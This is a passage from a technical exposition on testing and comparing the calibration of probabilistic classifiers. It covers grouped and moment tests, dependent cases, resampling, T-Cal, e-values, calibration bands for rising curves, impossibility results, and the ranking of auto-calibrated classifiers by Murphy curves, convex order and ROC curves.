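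Scores from a held-out record have no such constraint, so each group contributes a full degree of freedom. Subtracting 2 from the total makes the test reject too often. With ten groups, a calibrated classifier would fail a nominal 5 percent test about 11 percent of the time, and with four groups about 20 percent. The subtraction would give D a p-value of 0.02 instead of 0.10.

The chi-squared distribution is also only an approximation, and it needs enough expected events and non-events in each group. D's first group has only one expected event. On held-out data, an evaluator with small groups can instead simulate outcomes from the scores, as for consistency bands, and count how often the simulated statistic exceeds the observed one.

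One widely used rule for testing fitted logistic models increases the number of groups with the size of the record but keeps the usual chi-squared distribution. Ebrahim and colleagues found that under this rule, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test either rejected correct models up to 12 percent of the time or lost all its power. In a record of 8,873 patients, the test also missed a clear misfit under this rule that it detected with groups of 25. Ebrahim and colleagues recommend groups of about that size, with a normal approximation that accounts for the number of groups.

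*Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (2019) advises against using the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to assess or prove calibration. None of the tests in this section can prove calibration, because a high p-value can also mean that the record is too small or that the test cannot detect the kind of error present.

### Dependent cases

All the p-values so far assume that the errors of different cases are independent, which auto-calibration does not guarantee. Suppose it rains on 65 percent of days that follow a rainy day and 15 percent of days that follow a dry one, which makes 30 percent of days overall. A forecaster who always states 0.3 is auto-calibrated, but the errors come in runs. The variance of their sum is three times what the formula gives, so the mean test at the 5 percent level would reject this forecaster about 26 percent of the time.

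Even ideal forecasts also have correlated errors when they are made several steps ahead. Tsyplakov examines forecasts of a Russian stock index ten trading days ahead, made every day. Two consecutive outcomes share nine of their ten daily changes, so the forecast errors are strongly correlated. Tsyplakov considers calculating the standard error the most delicate part of moment tests, and warns that likelihood-ratio tests based on regressions are not robust to this kind of correlation.

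The usual solution is a standard error that includes the covariances. Write u_t for l(S)(Y − S) on day t. The estimator of Newey and West replaces the variance of the sum by

Σ u_t² + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/(L + 1)) Σ_t u_t u_{t−k},

with k running from 1 to a chosen maximum lag L. The weights shrink as the days move further apart. Krüger and Ziegel use such standard errors in Mincer–Zarnowitz regressions for two forecasts of stock-market volatility over 3,580 days. One forecast has an intercept of 0.029 (standard error 0.030) and a slope of 1.010 (0.022), and the other has 0.015 (0.051) and 1.003 (0.046). Neither differs significantly from (0, 1). The first explains 64 percent of the variance in the outcome and the second 48 percent, a difference in discrimination that the test ignores by design.

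Repeated cases cause a similar error. If the 80 cases were 40 questions, each entered twice with the same score and outcome, the true variance would be twice the assumed variance. D's Z would fall from 2.75 to 1.95, and p would rise from 0.006 to 0.05. When answers to the same question are similar but not identical, the evaluator can add up l(S)(Y − S) within each question and estimate the variance from these totals. The test's reliability then depends on the number of questions, not the number of answers.

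### Trivial errors in large records

No real classifier is exactly auto-calibrated, so any test with power against its errors will reject if the record is large enough. Adding 0.005 to each of A's scores gives an average z of −0.38 in the mean test with 1,000 cases, and −3.8 (p about 0.0002) with 100,000 cases. The change raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.000025, which few users would care about.

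*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) describes two modifications of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large records. One changes the reference distribution so that the test rejects only if the misfit exceeds a tolerated size. The other draws smaller samples of a standard size from the record, which keeps the test's sensitivity constant but gives up some of the data. Reporting the estimated error and its confidence interval next to the p-value serves the same purpose without a special test, and also shows when a record is too small to rule out a serious error.

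### Tests of a fitted logistic model

Many published comparisons of calibration tests concern a different null hypothesis. Ebrahim (2026), in the thesis *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, states it as

E[Y | x] = π(x, β),

where x stands for the recorded features of a case and π(x, β) is the probability from a logistic regression with coefficients β. The model must be right for every combination of features. This implies auto-calibration, but an auto-calibrated classifier can violate it.

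On the 80-case record, the event frequency for classifier B equals the score at both 0.2 and 0.7, so every test in this section gives B a statistic of zero. Suppose again that groups 1 and 3 live in the north and groups 2 and 4 in the south. B's scores predict 18 events in each region, but there are 14 in the north and 22 in the south. A moment test that multiplies Y − S by +1 in the south and −1 in the north gives z = 2.08 and p = 0.04. The result correctly reflects that B ignores the region, but it is not evidence against auto-calibration.

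The classical tests of a logistic model, such as Pearson's chi-squared test, compare observed and expected events for each combination of features. These tests need many cases per combination, but with a continuous feature such as age or weight, almost every case has its own combination, so the chi-squared approximation no longer holds. Statisticians have proposed more than fifty alternatives, and Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared over twenty of them in a simulation.

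The simulations used five distributions of the features and samples of 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 cases, and repeated every scenario 10,000 times. A test's false alarm rate was how often it rejected the correct model at the 5 percent level. Its power was how often it rejected models that lacked either a squared term or an interaction between two features, with a slight and a pronounced version of each omission. All the grouped tests used ten groups.

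- Pearson's test and the related deviance test had false-alarm rates approaching 100 percent in some scenarios.
- The Hosmer–Lemeshow test kept its false-alarm rate under control but had less power than the best alternatives, especially for slight errors.
- McCullagh's test, which standardizes Pearson's statistic correctly for this setting, detected the pronounced missing interaction more than 70 percent of the time with only 200 cases.
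- Spiegelhalter's test almost never rejected, whether or not the model was correct.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory recommend five tests and advise against relying on Spiegelhalter's test alone. Two of the five, McCullagh's test and the Osius–Rojek test, are standardized forms of Pearson's statistic. The le Cessie–van Houwelingen test smooths the errors over the features, and the Stute–Zhu test accumulates them. The GiViTI test extends Cox's line to a curve.

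That advice does not apply to held-out scores. Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients so that the errors Y − π are exactly uncorrelated with every feature in the model, and therefore with the log odds, which are a weighted sum of the features. Spiegelhalter's weight 1 − 2S is nearly proportional to the log odds unless the scores are extreme, so fitting the model forces the numerator of his statistic close to zero, while the denominator is still computed as if the errors could vary freely. Cox's line also has intercept 0 and slope 1 on the training data, whatever the true model, which is why the likelihood-ratio test of that line has essentially no power in the simulation. Neither constraint applies to D or to any other classifier on new cases.

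The ranking also depends on clean data. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, one grossly wrong feature value per thousand records raised the false-alarm rate of the GiViTI test and two other targeted tests to between 25 and 39 percent. Tests that group cases by fitted probability stayed near 5 percent, because an extreme record is only one of many in its group.

Ebrahim and El-Kotory also applied the tests to 188 births, 58 of which involved low birth weight. Their logistic model used the mother's age, weight, race and smoking status, but left out two interactions that earlier researchers had found in these data. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave p = 0.26, Spiegelhalter's test gave 0.87, and the five recommended tests gave values between 0.12 and 0.94. Only two tests rejected calibration, with p-values of 0.027 and 0.013. Both used repeated combinations of features and are only approximate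 in this setting. Ebrahim and El-Kotory conclude that nearly every test missed a real defect, which they see in a smoothed reliability diagram where the curve waves around the diagonal.

The evidence is weaker than that, because nobody knows the true model for these births, and with 188 cases a calibrated classifier would also produce a wavy curve. A missing interaction also doesn't necessarily harm calibration. For example, B ignores the region and is still calibrated. Tests that use only scores and outcomes can detect a missing interaction only to the extent that it bends the calibration curve.

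## Tests against any kind of departure, and their limits

Each test in the previous section multiplies the errors Y − S by functions of the score that the evaluator picks in advance, and it misses miscalibration when these products average to zero. Other tests do not specify the shape of the calibration curve in advance, but they need some weaker condition, such as a smooth or rising curve or a small number of distinct scores.

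### Drawing outcomes from the scores

Most measures of miscalibration have no convenient formula for their chance variation, but the simulation behind the consistency bands can be used to estimate it. The evaluator draws new outcomes a thousand times, using the scores as probabilities, and recomputes the measure each time. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. Bröcker and Smith introduced this *consistency resampling* in 2007 to put error bars on reliability diagrams. Vaicenavicius and colleagues used it to test calibration with ECE as the statistic, redrawing the scores as well as the outcomes.

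If D's scores were correct, 7.6 percent of records with 20 cases at each score would have an ECE of 0.10 or more. D's observed ECE is exactly 0.10, so p = 0.08.

Lane contrasts the method with the ordinary bootstrap, which draws whole cases from the record with replacement and keeps their outcomes. The bootstrap shows how uncertain the estimated error is. A p-value is based on the errors expected from a calibrated classifier, so the outcomes have to be simulated from the scores.

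Resampling gives valid p-values for any statistic and any sample size, provided the cases are independent. It doesn't correct weaknesses in the statistic, so an ECE with wide bins still misses errors that cancel within a bin.

### Running totals

For a classifier with a few distinct scores, Wüthrich (2024), in *Auto-Calibration Tests for Discrete Finite Regression Functions*, gives three tests whose large-sample distributions are fully known. Let R_k be the sum of Y − S over the n_k cases with the k-th score s_k. If the classifier is auto-calibrated, these sums are approximately independent and normal in a large record, with mean zero and variance n_k s_k(1 − s_k). (Wüthrich's outcomes can be any positive amounts, such as insurance claims, and then the variance has to come from past data. For 0/1 outcomes the scores supply it.)

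One test divides each R_k by its standard deviation and takes the largest result. Another takes the largest running total R_1 + … + R_k. These totals behave like a random walk with normal steps of known size, so a short simulation gives the p-value. The third adds up the squares of the R_k with weights that decline from the lowest score to the highest. Dividing each square by the variance of its R_k, instead of applying these weights, gives the grouped chi-squared test of the previous section.

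On the 80-case record, D's sums are 1, 3, −2 and −2. If A's scores are all 0.1 too high, its sums are −2 at every score. The table gives the p-values for both.

| Statistic | D | A with 0.1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single sum, standardized | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Largest running total | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Weighted sum of squares | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Grouped chi-squared | 0.10 | 0.26 |

D's running total climbs to 4 and then returns to zero, because its errors change sign halfway. For the shifted version of A, the total falls steadily to −8. A running total is therefore good at finding errors that keep the same sign over a long range of scores, but poor at finding ones that alternate. Wüthrich did not study the power of the tests and left their extension to continuous scores as an open problem.

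### Pairs of cases

If the scores near 0.15 are too low, then two cases with scores near 0.15 will tend to have errors of the same sign, and the product of the errors will tend to be positive. Kernel tests average

k(S_i, S_j) (Y_i − S_i)(Y_j − S_j)

over all pairs of different cases. The *kernel* k is a weight that shrinks as the two scores move apart. For a calibrated classifier and independent cases, every product averages zero. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah built measures of miscalibration from kernels in 2019 and argued that their estimates can serve as test statistics, including for many classes.

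The result depends on how quickly the kernel declines as the two scores move apart. If D's pairs get a weight of 1 when the two scores are equal and 0 otherwise, the products add up to 3.1, only 0.4 standard deviations above zero. If the weight is 1 whenever both scores lie on the same side of one half, the total is 17.1, or 1.8 standard deviations above zero. If every pair has a weight of 1, the total is negative because D's errors cancel. A kernel test has the most power when the kernel's width matches the range over which the errors keep their sign.

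The evaluator rarely knows that range. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, deal with this by trying many widths. Their test sorts the cases into m equal-width bins and computes

T = Σ (n_b / n) [ (mean error in bin b)² − (1/n_b²) Σ (Y − S)² ].

The inner sum runs over the n_b cases in the bin and removes the product of each case with itself, which would add noise. T is therefore a kernel statistic that uses only pairs of cases from the same bin.

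Lee and colleagues prove that the test can fail badly if the evaluator skips the subtraction and instead simulates the null distribution of the uncorrected sum. For example, suppose each bin has five cases with a score of 0.3. If the classifier is calibrated, the expected squared gap is 0.3 × 0.7/5 = 0.042. If the true probability is 0.25, it is 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.75/5 = 0.040. The miscalibrated classifier has the smaller expected value because outcomes vary less when the true probability is closer to 0 or 1.

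The theory behind T-Cal assumes that the gap c(s) − s is a smooth function of the score. Lee and colleagues measure smoothness by a number r, where r = 1 means that the gap can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in score. With n cases, the best number of bins is of order n^(2/(4r+1)), and the test reliably detects calibration errors of order n^(−2r/(4r+1)) or larger. Lee and colleagues also prove that no test can improve on this order. For r = 1, the number of bins grows like n^0.4, faster than the n^(1/3) that is best for drawing the calibration curve. Halving the smallest detectable error then takes 5.7 times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a test with one well-chosen function. With ten classes, T-Cal would need about 90 times as many.

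In practice r is unknown, so the adaptive version runs the test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and divides the significance level by the number of runs. With 10,000 cases, that means 24 runs, each at a level of about 0.002. The adaptive version loses only a logarithmic factor in sensitivity. The paper's explicit thresholds are conservative, and Lee and colleagues recommend consistency resampling instead.

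In a simulation with a rapidly oscillating curve and 10,000 cases, T-Cal missed miscalibration far less often than Cox's regression test or a resampled ECE with a fixed number of bins. The comparison favours T-Cal, because the way both competitors are constructed makes them weak at detecting oscillations. Lee and colleagues also tested nine trained image classifiers, using only the top-class probability. T-Cal rejected calibration for all nine, whose ECEs ranged from 2 to 15 percent. Its power guarantee also requires scores that spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, while the scores of accurate classifiers tend to cluster near 0 or 1.

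### Learning the function from other data

The moment tests in the previous section would be ideal if we knew the right function of the score to use. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, learns this function from data in four steps.

1. Divide the data into the part on which the classifier was trained, a second part, and a test part.
2. Fit a rival model to the first two parts together. The rival is a sum of many small decision trees, each added to reduce the error of the ones before it.
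3. Average the rival's predictions over cases with the same score s, interpolating between scores. Set h(s) = 1 if the average is above s and h(s) = −1 if it is below.
4. On the test part, divide the mean of h(S)(Y − S) by its standard error. For an auto-calibrated classifier the result is approximately standard normal.

If the rival is poor, the false-alarm rate stays correct, but the test loses power. For D, the rival only has to be right that the low scores are too low and the high ones too high. With those signs, the 80-case record gives z = 2.12 and p = 0.03, a clearer result than any running-total or kernel test. The cases used to find the signs can't also be used in the test.

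Gatti tried the method on 500,000 synthetic motor insurance policies, where the outcome is the number of claims and the true claim rates are known. With 20 percent of the policies held out for testing, it rejected all six fitted models that used the policy features, with p-values below 10⁻⁹. A running-total test by Denuit and colleagues rejected three of the six. It gave p = 0.47 for a standard regression, for which Gatti's test gave p below 10⁻³². Neither test rejected the true rates or a constant prediction. These results come from one very large dataset with a strong rival model, and Gatti does not expect the test to be more powerful in every case.

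### Betting against the scores

An ordinary p-value is valid for one look at the data. An evaluator who recomputes it every week and stops when it falls below 0.05 will eventually reject many calibrated classifiers. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using *e-values*. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, and it can be interpreted as the payoff of a bet against that hypothesis.

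Suppose a skeptic thinks the probability of an event is q rather than the stated S. The skeptic's stake is multiplied by q/S if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − S) if it doesn't. For a score of 0.15 and q = 0.3, the factors are 2 and 0.82. If the score is right, the expected factor is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.82 = 1, so the skeptic cannot expect to gain. If the true probability is 0.3, the expected factor is 1.18. The factors multiply from case to case, and q may depend on everything seen so far. For a calibrated forecaster, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1/20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every case and reject calibration as soon as it reaches that level.

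A skeptic who knew the true probabilities would finish the 80-case record against D with 24 times the initial stake. A real skeptic has to learn q from earlier cases and would finish with less. Henzi and colleagues estimate q by isotonic regression. They prove that the logarithm of an ideal e-value, which averages over all possible orders of the cases, grows in proportion to the number of cases for essentially every kind of miscalibration. The ideal e-value takes too long to compute, and a practical version had less power in simulations than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Henzi and colleagues don't regard this as a serious drawback, because people often complain that the older test rejects everything in large records. When they applied the Hosmer–Lemeshow test to one set of predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan, it gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, depending on the bins.

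When cases depend on one another, the bet tests whether each outcome has probability S given all earlier scores and outcomes, which is a stronger property than auto-calibration. The rain forecaster from the previous section, who always states 0.3, is auto-calibrated, but a skeptic who notices that rainy days come in runs will still make money.

*Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) uses a related idea for a fixed batch. It chooses the alternative using one part of the data and computes a likelihood ratio on the rest. The tests had high power in medium and large samples. The paper also shows that the classical likelihood-ratio test of calibration requires the scores to rank the true means correctly. Under that assumption, a classifier can be calibrated only if all its predicted probabilities equal the true ones, which excludes classifiers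 like B.

### A band for a rising curve

Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, assume only that c(s) never falls as s rises. From this they construct a band that contains the whole curve with a probability of at least 95 percent. (The bands on the CORP diagram cover each score separately.)

If the curve never falls, every case in a run of consecutive scores has an event probability at least as high as the case with the lowest score. A run with few events therefore puts an upper limit on c at its lowest score and at every score below that. Similarly, a run with many events puts a lower limit on c at its highest score and at every score above that. Each limit is an exact binomial confidence limit, and the band at a given score uses the tightest limits. N distinct scores give N(N + 1)/2 runs with two limits each, so each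 limit gets an error probability of 0.05/(N² + N). For D, there are 10 runs and 20 limits, each with an error probability of 0.0025.

The table shows the resulting 95 percent band on the 80-case record and on a record of 8,000 cases with the same event frequencies.

| D's score | Band with 80 cases | Band with 8,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.41 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.63 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
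| 0.70 | 0.28 to 0.87 | 0.57 to 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 to 0.97 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

With 80 cases, the band contains all of D's scores and rules out hardly anything. With 8,000 cases, it excludes all four.

The band is wider than it needs to be, since it contained the true curve in more than 99.8 percent of simulated records. It is narrowest near 0 and 1, which suits rare events. For continuous scores, Dimitriadis and colleagues put the minimum at about 5,000 cases. The guarantee no longer holds if the true curve decreases anywhere, but the lower limit may then rise above the upper one, so checking for a crossing tests the assumption that the curve never decreases. In simulations with a strongly wavy curve, the limits crossed in 81 percent of records with 2,048 cases. With a much gentler wave, it took 32,768 cases to reach 89 percent.

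Delong, Gatti and Wüthrich (2025), in *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family*, extend the construction to outcomes such as claim counts and amounts. They also point out that using fewer runs makes the correction for each limit milder but leaves fewer limits to choose from, and that no choice of runs is best in general.

### What no test can find

Every method so far relies on some condition, and for continuous scores this is unavoidable. Lee and colleagues consider all classifiers whose gap c(s) − s is a continuous function and whose calibration error is at least 0.1. They prove that, for any number of cases n, any test that rejects calibrated classifiers with probability at most α has a worst-case probability of at least 1 − α of missing such a classifier. In the worst case, a test at the 5 percent level can thus do no better than rejecting 5 percent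 of the time at random. The same result holds for constants other than 0.1.

An example shows why no test can reliably detect every departure from calibration. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Divide that range into 100 million equal cells, and in each cell toss a coin to decide whether the true probability is 0.1 above the score or 0.1 below it. The calibration error is 0.1 however the coins fall. In a record of 1,000 cases, the chance that any two share a cell is at most 0.005. If no two do, the outcome of a case with score s has probability (s + 0.1)/2 + (s − 0.1)/2 = s over the coin tosses, exactly as for a calibrated classifier. Averaged over the coin tosses, a test at the 5 percent level therefore rejects with probability at most 0.055, so there is at least one pattern of coin tosses that it rejects with no more than that probability. Joining the cells with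 steep ramps would make the curve of true probabilities continuous and barely change these results.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues is compatible with the result of Henzi and colleagues that their ideal e-value detects essentially every departure. A large enough sample will reveal the errors of any fixed curve, but the theorem shows that no sample size works for all curves at once, because for any given number of cases some curve oscillates too fast for its errors to be detected.

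How much these undetectable errors matter depends on the classifier and the user. Lee and colleagues argue informally that neural networks could have smooth calibration curves, but concede that one of the argument's assumptions is essentially unverifiable. They expect smoothness to fail for decision trees trained on discrete features. Errors that alternate this fast average out over any interval of scores, so a user who takes a precaution whenever the score exceeds a threshold would do almost as well as with a calibrated score that separates the cases equally well at that threshold. The errors matter mainly to someone who relies on the exact value of an individual score.

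The argument fails when many cases share each score, because the outcomes of those cases show whether the score is too high or too low. This is why Wüthrich's tests do not need to assume smoothness.

### Close enough

D is wrong at every score, but on the 80-case record none of the running-total tests rejects it, and neither does the resampled ECE or the band. Lee and colleagues accept that failing to reject a classifier does not establish that it is calibrated, but say one may use it as if it were until contrary evidence appears. This advice is reasonable only if the test had a good chance of detecting an error that would matter.

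When the record is large, even trivial errors lead these tests to reject calibration. Lee and colleagues extend T-Cal to a null hypothesis of small miscalibration, but the tolerated error must shrink at a set rate as the record grows, so it is not a fixed tolerance such as 2 percentage points.

An evaluator can use the band to check calibration against a fixed tolerance ε, the largest acceptable gap, by comparing the band with the strip from s − ε to s + ε. If the band lies inside the strip at every score, the evaluator can conclude that the classifier is calibrated to within ε. If the band lies wholly outside the strip at some score, the error is too large. Otherwise the data are inconclusive. Delong and colleagues describe the same two tests, one with calibration as the null hypothesis and one with it as the alternative.

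On the 8,000-case record, D's largest gap is at the score of 0.15, where the band for the gap runs from 0.12 to 0.18. So D passes at a tolerance of 0.2, fails at 0.1 and is undecided at 0.15. With 80 cases, the gap at that score could be as large as 0.48. A, with 8,000 cases and the same event frequencies, would pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the band to predictions of low birth weight, fitting three models to American birth records from 2017 and holding out a million births. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test rejected all three models with p-values of essentially zero, but the band showed clear miscalibration in only two. The first model's band contained the diagonal everywhere, and a prediction of 5 percent corresponded to a true risk between 4.6 and 6.7 percent. In one of the other two, the limits crossed for predictions between 0.1 and 2.7 percent, so its curve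 must decrease somewhere in that range. In the other, the predictions below 10 percent were wrong, and those probably matter most to doctors.

### Choosing a test

The evaluator should choose the test before looking at the outcomes. The choice depends mostly on the number of cases, on whether scores repeat, and on whether the outcomes arrive all at once.

Repeated updates of the forecast for a single event need their own method. Wilkinson and Ferro show that their condition for such a sequence holds exactly when the forecasts, followed by the outcome, form a *martingale*, meaning that the next value, given the forecasts so far, equals the current one on average. They propose a test that uses the probability integral transform and needs no assumption about the size of the updates.

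| Situation | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| A few distinct scores | Grouped test, or a running total if errors of one sign are likely, with outcomes drawn from the scores |
| Continuous scores, a few hundred cases | One test from the previous section aimed at the likeliest error, with an interval for its size |
| Continuous scores, thousands of cases | Adaptive T-Cal |
| A very large record with the features of each case | Gatti's test with a rival model |
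| 5,000 cases or more, and a need to show that calibration is good enough | Band for a rising curve, with a stated tolerance |
| Outcomes that arrive over time, with repeated checks | E-values |
| Repeated updates of the forecast for one event | Wilkinson and Ferro's martingale test |

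## Comparing two auto-calibrated classifiers

Classifiers B and E are both auto-calibrated, so no calibration test can help a user choose between them, no matter how much data is available. Proper scoring rules can rank them differently. B has the lower expected Brier penalty and E has the lower expected logarithmic penalty, because the two rules give different weight to different users of the scores.

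### One penalty for each threshold

Take again the precaution that costs t and averts a loss of 1. A user who trusts the scores takes it whenever S > t. Somebody who knew the outcome in advance would pay t if the event was coming and nothing otherwise. Compared with that person, the user wastes t by acting when no event follows, and loses an extra 1 − t by not acting when the event happens. Twice this excess is the *elementary penalty* at threshold t:

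- 2t if S > t and Y = 0,
- 2(1 − t) if S < t and Y = 1,
- 0 if the user made the right choice.

If S = t, the user has no reason to prefer either choice. Dimitriadis and colleagues, in their paper comparing the solar flare forecasts, set the penalty in this case to 2t(1 − t) whatever the outcome. At t = 0.5 every wrong choice has a penalty of 1, so the mean elementary penalty is the error rate.

Classifier D gives group 3 a score of 0.70, although the event probability in that group is 0.6. A user with t = 0.65 acts because the score is above the threshold, and the expected penalty is 2 × 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.52. The expected penalty for not acting is 2 × 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.42.

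The elementary penalty is a proper rule for every t, and all other proper rules are mixtures of these penalties. For the Brier rule the mixture gives equal weight to all thresholds. If Y = 0, the penalties for thresholds below s add up to the integral of 2t from 0 to s, which is s². If Y = 1, the penalties for thresholds above s add up to the integral of 2(1 − t) from s to 1, which is (1 − s)². Any other proper rule has its own weights w(t) ≥ 0:

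ℓ(s, y) = ∫ w(t) ℓ_t(s, y) dt,

where ℓ_t is the elementary penalty. (A rule may also put a lump of weight on a single threshold.) Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966 and to Mark Schervish in 1989, and extend it to forecasts of quantities. In Savage's construction from a convex function φ, the weight at t is φ″(t)/2.

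The logarithmic rule gives threshold t the weight 1/(2t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1, so users with very low or very high thresholds count heavily. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to this in 1998, writing that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable.

Choosing a proper rule therefore means deciding how much each kind of user counts. Plotting the mean elementary penalty against t avoids this choice. The plot is the classifier's *Murphy curve*, and Ehm and colleagues call a plot that compares several of them a Murphy diagram. The area under the curve is the mean Brier penalty, and the height at t = 0.5 is the error rate. If one classifier's curve is nowhere above another's, the first classifier *dominates* the second. Its expected penalty is then no higher under any proper rule, because mixing elementary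 penalties with nonnegative weights preserves their order.

For example, A dominates D. Their curves differ only where t lies between one of D's scores and the corresponding true probability, and D's curve is higher there. The area between the curves is 0.01125, which is D's miscalibration under the Brier rule. The recalibrated version of any classifier likewise dominates the original, since recalibration never raises the expected penalty under a proper rule.

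### When one classifier is better for everybody

If two classifiers are auto-calibrated, the comparison depends only on how their scores are distributed. Savage's form of a proper rule makes the proof short. The expected penalty is

E[φ(Y) − φ(S) − φ′(S)(Y − S)] = E φ(Y) − E φ(S),

because the error Y − S of an auto-calibrated classifier is uncorrelated with every function of the score, including φ′(S). The term E φ(Y) is the same for all classifiers. The first classifier therefore dominates the second exactly when

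E φ(S₁) ≥ E φ(S₂) for every convex function φ.

When this condition holds, probabilists say that S₁ is larger than S₂ in *convex order*. DeGroot and Fienberg proved the result in 1983 for classifiers with finitely many scores. Krüger and Ziegel generalized it to forecasts of the mean of any quantity.

Their proof works threshold by threshold, and it yields a practical check. For an auto-calibrated classifier, the expected elementary penalty is

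2b(1 − t) − 2 E max(S − t, 0),

where b is the base rate. Only the last term depends on the classifier, so it is enough to compare the average excess of the score over t. Between neighbouring scores this average is a straight line in t. If the two classifiers use finitely many scores, one need only compare them at those scores.

A gives 0.1 to half of the cases that B scores 0.2 and 0.3 to the other half, so A's scores spread out around B's score but still average 0.2. A likewise splits the cases that B scores 0.7 evenly between 0.6 and 0.8. The average of a convex function over two points is at least its value at their midpoint, so A is larger than B in convex order and dominates it. The converse is a 1965 theorem of Volker Strassen. If one distribution is larger than another in convex order, it can be produced by spreading out each value of the smaller one while keeping that value as the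 average.

In finance such spreading is unwelcome, because a risk-averse investor prefers the less variable of two payoffs with the same mean. Krüger and Ziegel point out that for auto-calibrated forecasts it is an advantage. The condition of auto-calibration is essential. D's scores are larger than A's in convex order, since D pushes A's scores outwards and leaves the mean unchanged, yet A dominates D. Without auto-calibration, the formula for the elementary penalty has a third term,

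−2 E[(c(S) − S) · 1(S > t)],

where 1(S > t) is 1 if the score exceeds t and 0 otherwise. At t = 0.65, the greater spread of D's scores lowers its penalty by 0.075 relative to A's, but this third term adds 0.10. The result is 0.265 for D and 0.24 for A.

For equally common groups, one can check convex order by adding up the scores from the lowest to the highest.

| Running total of scores | 1 group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups |
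|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.80 |

All totals end at 1.80 because the classifiers have the same mean score. One classifier is larger than another in convex order, or dominates it, if its running total is never higher than the other's. A therefore dominates the other three, and B and E both dominate C. Neither B nor E dominates the other, because B's total is higher than E's after one group, lower after two and higher after three.

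Dividing the totals by 1.80 gives the *Lorenz curve*, which economists draw for incomes. For each fraction of the cases, counted from the lowest score up, the curve shows their share of the total score. In Delong and Wüthrich's version of the result, one auto-calibrated predictor dominates another exactly when its Lorenz curve is nowhere above the other's.

### More information and different information

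A dominates B because A uses all the information B uses and more. Holzmann and Eulert proved in 2014 that extra information, used correctly, never worsens a forecaster's expected score under any proper scoring rule. Krüger and Ziegel derive this from convex order when one forecaster has all the information the other has. By the tower property, averaging A's predicted probabilities over the cases where B predicts a given probability gives back B's prediction, so A's predictions are a spread-out version of B's.

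One classifier can dominate another without using all the information the other uses. The auto-calibrated classifier from the first section uses only the region and gives scores of 0.35 in the north and 0.55 in the south. Its running totals are 0.35, 0.70, 1.25 and 1.80, never below B's, so B dominates it. Yet B doesn't use the region, and the regional classifier doesn't distinguish the lower half of the population from the upper half. B's scores don't spread the regional scores case by case either, because B's mean score is 0.45 in both regions rather than 0.35 in the north and 0.55 in the south. Strassen's theorem guarantees only that some random spreading of 0.35 and 0.55 produces scores with the same distribution as B's.

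A dominated classifier can therefore still be useful. Someone with both B's score and the regional score can identify the group and so reconstruct A. Dominance determines which classifier to use if only one is available.

### When the curves cross

Neither B nor E dominates the other. The table gives their expected elementary penalties at three thresholds, with A and C for comparison.

| Threshold t | A | B | C | E |
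|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.220 |

At t = 0.15, B's users act in every case, just like C's users, because B's lowest score is 0.2. E's users don't act in group 1, where the event probability is only 0.1. At t = 0.5, B does better because its users act in group 3, where the probability is 0.6. E's users don't act there because E gives that group a score of 0.45. At t = 0.7, only E can single out group 4.

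The two Murphy curves cross at t = 0.3 and t = 0.6. E is better between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.6 and 0.8, and the area between the curves is 0.005 in each of these ranges. B is better between 0.3 and 0.6, where the area is 0.01125. With equal weight on all thresholds, B is better by 0.00125, the difference between their Brier penalties. E is better under the logarithmic rule, which puts more weight on the outer ranges.

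The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve also shows this comparison. For each threshold, it plots the hit rate (the share of events with scores above the threshold) against the false alarm rate (the share of non-events with scores above it). A curve nearer the upper left corner means better discrimination. The ROC curve of an auto-calibrated classifier is always concave. It depends only on the distribution of the scores, because a share s of the cases with score s are events.

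Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves of two auto-calibrated classifiers cross the same number of times as their Murphy curves. In particular, one classifier dominates the other exactly when its ROC curve is nowhere below the other's. The ROC curves of B and E cross twice, at false alarm rates of about 0.19 and 0.49.

The running totals show why the numbers of crossings agree. Suppose a clinic can treat only a fixed share of its patients. It takes those with the highest scores and breaks ties at random.

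| Share treated | Events reached with B | Events reached with E |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 39% | 44% |
| One half | 78% | 69% |
| Three quarters | 89% | 94% |

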